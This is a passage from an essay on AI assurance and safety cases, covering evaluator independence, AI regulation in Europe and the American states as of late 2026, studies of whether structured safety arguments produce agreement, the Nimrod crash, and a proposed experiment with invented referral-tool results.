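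Other evaluators have more direct financial ties to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to embed evaluators, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. With a pooled fund, a company could not punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract. Anthropic states in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Accenture has another interest in the result because it helps businesses and governments deploy AI.

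### Why Cotra wants evidence and not verdicts

Cotra's main concern is technical standards for AI companies. She expects that keeping the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low will require shared standards, enforced across the industry and between countries. To write them, people need to know how serious the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. If an evaluator spends months inside a company and reports only that the risk is low, engineers elsewhere learn almost nothing they could use to write a standard.

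Cotra considers companies' claims too vague to verify, so evaluators should spend less time verifying them and more time producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about the risk and look for creative ways to test them, as scientists do. Published evidence would also help companies learn from each other. Competitors face legal and social obstacles to sharing details in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents, which seldom give enough detail for them to copy the methods. Scientists outside the industry could also take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have less to gain than company employees from moving fast.

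Cotra wants competitors to be able to reproduce each other's safety methods, while Anthropic redacts material to avoid helping competitors build more powerful models. These aims conflict because the same detail about training could help a competitor do both. A company might be able to publish how often its monitors catch planted acts of sabotage without revealing how it trains its models, but a rival could do little with that rate unless it also knew how the monitors worked. Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

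Her argument is partly a challenge to assurance cases. An investigator who sets out to prove or disprove a company's claims may never ask a question that the company left out. But readers who have evidence without an argument may not know which results should change their minds. The hospital could publish how long each routine letter waited for a nurse, with patients' details removed, and let anyone analyse the figures. Readers could see from the assurance case why a wait of six working days matters, because the claim that nurses catch misses in time assumes a wait of no more than five.

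### Regulators who can refuse

Publishing evidence may persuade a company to change its plans, but in some industries a company needs official permission to operate. In 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, Britain made the operators of offshore installations write safety cases. An operator must show that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and is controlling the risks. It must consult the workers' safety representatives when it prepares the case, and it may not operate the installation until the regulator accepts the case.

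The regulator can refuse permission, which gives its objections a force that METR's lack. If the regulator doubts a warrant, the operator has to repair the argument, change the installation or leave it idle. The workers cannot refuse permission, but they can take part before the decision, and the regulator can ask how the operator dealt with their concerns. A regulator can still accept a bad argument, and the Nimrod's approved safety case did not prevent its crash.

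The European Union's machinery rules give an outside assessor similar power over some uses of AI. When Adler and Klaes wrote in 2022, the EU's Machinery Directive and its supporting standards did not cover safety functions based on machine learning, so manufacturers had no clear way to show that such products complied. In 2023 the EU adopted the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive and is due to apply from January 2027. Under the new regulation, an independent assessor must examine a safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning before the manufacturer can sell it.

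The manufacturer has to document its risk assessment. The regulation doesn't require an assurance case, but a German technical rule for autonomous systems, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, makes "trustworthiness assurance cases" a central concept. A manufacturer could use such a case to explain to the assessor why its risk assessment is sufficient. The assessor would still need the rare combination of skills that the ExamAI participants discussed.

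### AI law in December 2026

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models do not need comparable permission under the main laws in Europe and the American states. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models through its AI Office. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Under the Act, these measures can include restricting or withdrawing a model. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Office to a risk, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies.

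Most of this enforcement relies on a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter have to explain in writing why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. This is close to an assurance case, but the companies don't have to use an explicit structure of claims and warrants, and the AI Office does not have to accept the justification before they release the model.

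Martino Lena objects that companies still decide for themselves what counts as an adequate justification, and that some of their value judgements look like technical methods. Her first example is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, which counted refusals as successes on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30, it scores 70% when refusals count as successes and 40% when they count as failures. Counting them as successes is more cautious for a safety decision, but it depends on a judgement about which mistake would be worse, and a regulator should be able to see and question that judgement.

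She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where companies have to make such choices. Each company would describe what it decided and why. The Office could then compare companies and investigate outliers without prescribing one right answer. In assurance-case terms, companies would have to state warrants that they now leave out. The proposal would let the Office see more of the argument, but it wouldn't give the Office any new power to prevent a release.

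California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and lets public bodies verify the disclosures. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the full version for five years. The state therefore has a better chance than the public of finding out what a company removed.

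California's attorney general can sue a company for violating its own framework or making false statements about catastrophic risk. But if a company honestly publishes a poor reason for releasing a model and keeps its other promises, the law has no procedure for rejecting that reason.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. The audits begin in 2028. This partly answers Gyges's last objection, because developers will no longer be able to choose whether to have an outside audit. But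 a yearly audit may come too late to affect a particular release. Anthropic, for example, assessed at least four new models between February and November 2026.

In Britain, AISI tests models before release only if developers cooperate. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by a House of Commons committee, discusses safety evidence before release. The government can reject a committee's recommendations, so the report does not itself oblige any developer to submit a case.

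| Regime | Does it require a structured argument? | Who can challenge the argument? | What happens if they reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore safety law | Yes, in any suitable format | The regulator, and workers' representatives during consultation | The installation may not operate |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 2027 | No, but it requires a documented risk assessment | An independent assessor, for certain machine-learning components | The manufacturer may not sell the product |
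| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No, but the voluntary code asks for a written justification | The AI Office, which the scientific panel can alert | The Office can request changes or withdrawal, and the Commission can impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | No, only a published framework and disclosures | The attorney general, but only for breaches of the law | Fines for breaches, but no power to refuse a release |
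| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No, only a published framework | State authorities, for breaches of the law | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | No, but it requires annual audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | The developer needs no auditor's permission to release a model |
| *Guardrails for growth* | Not unless the government acts on it | Parliament can question the government's response | No legal consequence for developers |

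These laws could make more use of assurance cases without prescribing every detail of the argument. Adler and Klaes suggest that a law could fix the first few steps of the argument and make the resulting high-level claims requirements. Companies would choose their own evidence for each claim, but they could not omit a claim because it was inconvenient. For example, the medical devices authority could require the maker of any referral tool to show that urgent patients do not wait longer than before. The company would then have to include false alarms in its case from the start, because they lengthen the urgent queue.

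## What studies show about whether assurance cases produce agreement

A law that makes companies include certain claims in their assurance cases is more useful if these structured arguments help people to agree, and to agree on the right answer. Researchers have seldom tested either effect, and most of the evidence comes from interviews, small pilots and accident reports.

### What would count as evidence

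Suppose the company is 90% confident that the referral tool is safe and the patients' group is 30% confident. After they read and discuss the assurance case, the figures are 80% and 60%. The gap has narrowed from 60 points to 20, which researchers can know only if they asked both parties beforehand. But the discussion might have narrowed the gap whatever the parties had read. To find out what the case added, researchers could have similar groups read and discuss the same evidence in an ordinary report. If the gap in those groups shrinks to 25 points, the case accounts for about 5 points of the 40-point change.

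Researchers could also check whether independent assessors reach the same verdict on the same case. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because two assessors who each accept 90% of cases at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the two assessors agree on 85% of cases, kappa is (85 − 82)/(100 − 82), or only about 0.17.

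Assessors can agree and still be wrong, so someone also has to check later whether the tool missed more urgent patients than the case predicted. The results of such checks are hard to interpret. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, report on a 2014 workshop about standards for safety-critical software, some of which require safety cases. An industry that follows a standard may have few accidents because its developers are careful people who would have built safe systems without it. Similarly, a hospital that insists on a good assurance case may be one whose nurses already read the routine letters promptly.

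The Japanese trial on medical data and the Dora workshops had no comparison group, and METR's issue counts mainly track revisions to a text.

### Two pilots of third-party assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for outside assessors and tried it on two real systems. They use "audit" for an examination of a system's results and "assurance" for one that also covers how the system was built.

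The assessors identify the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected people, and interview them about seven stages of the work, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it afterwards. They also collect data, code and documents. For each topic, they then grade the process and the outcome separately on a four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". On how well a system fits the organisation, for example, a team gets the lowest process grade if it never considered how people do the task today, and the lowest outcome grade if the existing way of working is better than the AI system. Finally, the assessors give the whole system one of four ratings, the lowest of which means they did not have enough access to judge it.

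This procedure does not produce an assurance case with claims and warrants. An assessor could grade the referral tool's testing "Intermediate" without arguing that such testing makes the tool safe enough. The pilots are still relevant because they show how people respond when outsiders question them systematically about an AI system.

One pilot took place at a large private firm that had built a tool to label business documents for later processing. The firm had already abandoned the tool when the researchers interviewed four employees. One said the project began because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. Another described "building something that no one was asking for". The team had not adequately consulted the intended users, who reacted badly to the tool in testing.

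The other pilot was at a public agency testing a system to help allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three end-users. One of these users wanted to know what effect the model would have on the people it was meant to help, but had no way to get concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on the system, which made it harder to find out the reasons for early decisions.

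Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance after giving them a ten-minute presentation. Most found the framework comprehensive and easy to learn, and liked the separate grades for process and outcome. One said that it promotes "a mutual understanding of what good looks like", which is the closest the study comes to addressing agreement.

The experts and employees were more worried about the effort involved. Each interview in the pilots lasted one to two hours, and participants thought this work would be hard to scale up. They suggested keeping it for high-risk systems, asking people only about the stages they knew, and replacing some interviews with emails. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues propose starting early, when mistakes are easier to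 correct and the people who made the decisions are still there.

Some participants without a technical background struggled with the questions. One housing worker doubted they had helped, because the questions were so far from their usual way of thinking, and thought people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. The researchers interviewed nobody from that group. In a negotiation, such questions would exclude the people with the most at stake, even if the assessors had invited them.

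Kim and colleagues measured how useful participants thought the framework was and report which problems the interviews uncovered, but they don't report whether people's views of either system moved closer together. The substantial agreement they found was between two of the researchers, who independently judged the themes in three interview transcripts. Three of the experts thought that differences between assessors' judgements could cause errors.

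The pilots are also a limited test of the framework. The researchers developed their grading scale using the first system, so it is unsurprising that the scale fitted it. They did not collect data on how well either model performed, so the outcome grades are largely untested. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, provided some of the funding. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, and say a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that follows organisations over time.

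### How practitioners gain confidence

The interviews with 19 practitioners found little enthusiasm for numerical confidence. The practitioners most often relied on peer review, checklists and searches for defeaters. They complained that formal methods of assessing confidence meant extra work, came with poor guidance and gave results that depended on who interpreted them.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports another set of interviews. The practitioners said cases helped people from different disciplines communicate about safety. Their main difficulties were a lack of software tools, a poor fit with the rest of the development process and a shortage of experienced staff. They recommended keeping safety arguments direct.

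People who communicate better may come to agree, but they may also find that they disagree more than they had thought. For example, a nurse who comes to understand the company's argument may discover that it depends on her reading 300 letters a week. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners find useful and what gets in their way. But they can't measure how often reviews catch bad arguments, and practitioners' confidence in peer review is justified only if reviews usually catch them.

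### Whether reviewers find the same flaws

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues collected eight publicly available safety arguments and examined three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two concerned European air traffic, and the third concerned a proposed store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay. Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty.

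| Safety case | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Marked by both | Marked by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The reviewers overlapped on only 8 of the 46 items. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more flaws, not to measure consistency. A weak inference repeated 15 times in the first case also distorts the count, because reviewer B marked it every time and reviewer A marked only the first few. But the overlap is still low if the repeated inference counts as a single flaw. Reviewer A then found 12 flaws in the first case and reviewer B found 4, with only one in common. Each also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but they chose different passages.

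Both reviewers noticed a serious gap in the airspace case. The argument that the whole airspace would be safe relied on each region being safe, and did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a neighbouring region.

The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times. For the airspace case, this method gives 10 × 8 / 4, or 20 flaws, of which the reviewers found 14. The estimate assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to spot. Since both reviewers are more likely to notice obvious flaws, the true number could well be higher.

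The two agreed much more on their overall impression. Both found the waste store's case the most compelling, and after discussion they agreed on a list of flaws for each case, dropping one that reviewer A had marked. Discussion can help reviewers agree, at least when they are colleagues with no stake in the system. But a hospital that appoints one reviewer may get a list of objections that depends heavily on whom it chose. It would do better to have two people read the case separately and then discuss it.

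### Diagrams, tables and ordinary text

Reviewers might miss fewer flaws if the argument were easier to read, but experts give conflicting advice on how to present it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends using pictures rather than text, where possible, to tell executives how much confidence to place in a case, since they may have little technical background. *Assurance Arguments for the Non-Graphically-Inclined*, published by NASA, says that some people find graphical notations difficult to read and gives examples of two alternatives, one structured like a monograph and the other like a table.

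Both recommendations could be right for different readers. An executive looking for the weakest branch of the argument may find it fastest in a coloured diagram, while a patient may prefer a page of text that explains why the branch matters. Readers' preferences don't reliably show which format works better, because a tidy diagram can make people feel that they understand an argument when they have missed a gap in it. A fair comparison would give people the same argument in each format and count the flaws they find.

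There is some indirect evidence that breaking an argument into steps helps people judge it. Ought (2020), a research organisation, asked people to distinguish true claims from false ones. People who judged a claim without a breakdown did no better than chance, but judgements improved when the claim came with one or two levels of smaller claims that people could evaluate separately. The analysis was exploratory, and Ought acknowledges methodological limitations.

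That setting differs from a negotiation. The experimenters knew which claims were true, but nobody at the hospital knows the tool's real miss rate. The judges had no job or treatment at stake and did not have to reach an agreement with someone who wanted the opposite result. Some of the improvement may also have come from the information in the smaller claims rather than their arrangement, and an ordinary report with the same information might have helped as much.

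### What it means for an assurance case to "work"

In *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, a report sponsored by NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) used published literature and interviews to identify seven claims that people make for assurance cases. None of the seven is that the parties come to agree. The claims include that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, allocate responsibility better, and offer an efficient route to certification.

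Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), call this report a valuable step but point out that it relies on self-reported experience and on literature with little systematic testing. They judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be weak, even though all three work at the University of York, where much of the research on safety cases began, and had no obvious reason to be harsh. They add that weak evidence does not mean the method is useless, and that researchers have not tested most other safety activities well either.

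Habli, Alexander and Hawkins want researchers to compare safety cases with other uses of the same effort. A hospital that pays for an assurance case might otherwise have paid for another 5,000 test letters or a stricter checklist. *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases* (Graydon, 2020) had proposed testing whether one kind of argument gives a certain person more of a certain benefit than an alternative does. One such hypothesis could be that a GSN diagram helps a regulator find more faults than a free-text report does. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins object that such a hypothesis omits the kind of system and the setting, which may matter more than the notation.

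They illustrate this with two aircraft systems. Engineers have a good understanding of the software that controls a conventional aircraft's wheel brakes, so a more rigorous argument about it may make little difference. Software that lets an unmanned aircraft taxi by itself is much less familiar, and a clearer argument might prevent accidents. To test this, researchers would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the summary that an existing software standard requires. They would assess how well engineers understood the dangers, then count software-related safety events over five years of operation.

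Such a study would be expensive, and few companies would pay to assure the same system more than once. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore expect researchers to rely mostly on observing real projects. They also ask for a step-by-step explanation of how a case produces its benefits, so that researchers know what to observe. If a case helps mainly by making its authors think more clearly, as Clymer expects, a study that tests only readers would miss most of the benefit.

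### The Nimrod case, accepted and wrong

The organisations responsible for the RAF Nimrod that crashed in 2006 had accepted its safety case, but Haddon-Cave's review found that the case was full of errors, had missed the main dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) connects Haddon-Cave's criticisms with three problems that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson has identified in the method. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. An engineer who has to show that an aircraft is safe will naturally collect successful tests and uneventful flights. She may then treat a missing inspection as a gap in the paperwork when it is a reason to inspect the aircraft.

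Another problem is writing the case after the system is finished. The Nimrod was already in service, so a serious objection could have meant grounding or modifying aircraft that the RAF was using. That adds to the pressure to conclude that there is no fault. Finally, people may treat the case as paperwork that is complete once every section contains something. Reviewers who share this attitude can approve a long case without asking whether it covers what could destroy the aircraft.

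Supporters of safety cases reply that the fault lay in how this one was prepared. Haddon-Cave himself concluded that proper skill, care and attention in preparing the case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. Hawkins agrees, and argues that engineers need a better process more than new notations or software. In his method, engineers write one level of the argument, look for ways it could be wrong, and deal with these before moving down to the next level. Independent reviewers examine the result, and the engineers keep it up to date while the system is in use.

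In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the first level of the argument covers the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before collecting evidence on any of these, the engineers would have to ask whether the argument is sound so far, for instance whether it leaves out a hazard.

The reply is convincing about the Nimrod, since a case that misses the key dangers has failed at its most basic task. It is weaker as a general defence, because if supporters credit the method whenever a system is safe and blame the preparation whenever one crashes, no accident can count against the method. To avoid this, they would have to define good preparation in advance and have assessors grade cases without knowing which systems later failed. Doctors also distinguish between how well a drug works when patients take it exactly as directed and how well it works in everyday life. The same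 distinction applies to assurance cases, and a hospital with tired staff and a deadline needs to know how well the method works in everyday use.

### A feasible experiment

Researchers could test the effect on readers fairly cheaply with an invented referral tool. They would ask volunteers how they feel about AI in hospitals and form groups of four, each with two people inclined to approve such a tool and two inclined to reject it. They would randomly give each group either an assurance case or an ordinary report. Equally skilled writers would produce the two documents, which would contain the same facts and take about the same time to read. Otherwise, any difference between the groups might only reflect the quality of the writing.

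Half of the groups with each document would read about a tool that meets an agreed safety limit. The other half would read about a tool that does not, in a document with planted flaws. Because the researchers planted the flaws, they would have a correct answer to compare with the groups' decisions. They might not have one in real disputes, because people often can't judge an argument's quality objectively when they share no assumptions about its subject (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023).

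The flaws should be of different kinds. For example, the company might test letters from large city hospitals and draw a conclusion about a rural clinic. A reader of the assurance case could find this flaw by comparing the evidence with the context. The company might also never mention false alarms, and this omission could be harder to notice if the set of sub-claims looks complete.

Each person would privately state their confidence in the tool's safety before reading, after reading and after the group's discussion. The researchers could see how far the two sides converged and whether reading or talking brought them together. Each person would also list the claims that mattered most to their decision, which would show whether people who agreed on the conclusion also agreed on the reasons. The group would then vote to approve or reject the tool, with a tie counting as rejection.

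The researchers have to measure accuracy as well as convergence, as these invented results show:

| What the groups read | Approve the safe tool | Approve the unsafe tool | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Assurance case, if it helps people find flaws | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Assurance case, if it only makes the tool sound safer | 80% | 60% | 60% |

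In both of the last two rows, the assurance case leads more groups to approve the safe tool, so an experiment that used only that tool could not distinguish them. In the last row, the assurance case increases approval just as much when the tool is dangerous.

The researchers would need about 78 groups for each kind of document to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.2² ≈ 78. The researchers have to count groups rather than individuals because members influence one another. With 80 groups for each kind of document, the experiment would need 640 volunteers for two hours each, or 1,280 hours in total, far less than a five-year study of working aircraft would require. Another 80 groups could read the assurance case as structured text without a diagram, to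 help separate the effect of the notation from that of the argument.

Volunteers have less to lose than a real patient or company, and Graydon and Holloway's workshop listed the difficulty of finding representative subjects as a practical obstacle to this kind of research. The researchers could repeat the experiment on a smaller scale with nurses, safety engineers and people who have waited for a cardiology appointment. They could also give teams the same raw evidence, ask some to write an assurance case and others an ordinary report, then count how many of the planted problems each team noticed.

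The last step would test whether the members of each group still agree after circumstances change. After the vote, the researchers would tell every group that the hospital had stopped its nurses from checking routine letters, then ask each person again how confident they were. If the members had approved the tool for the same reasons, their confidence should fall by similar amounts. Otherwise the group would split again.
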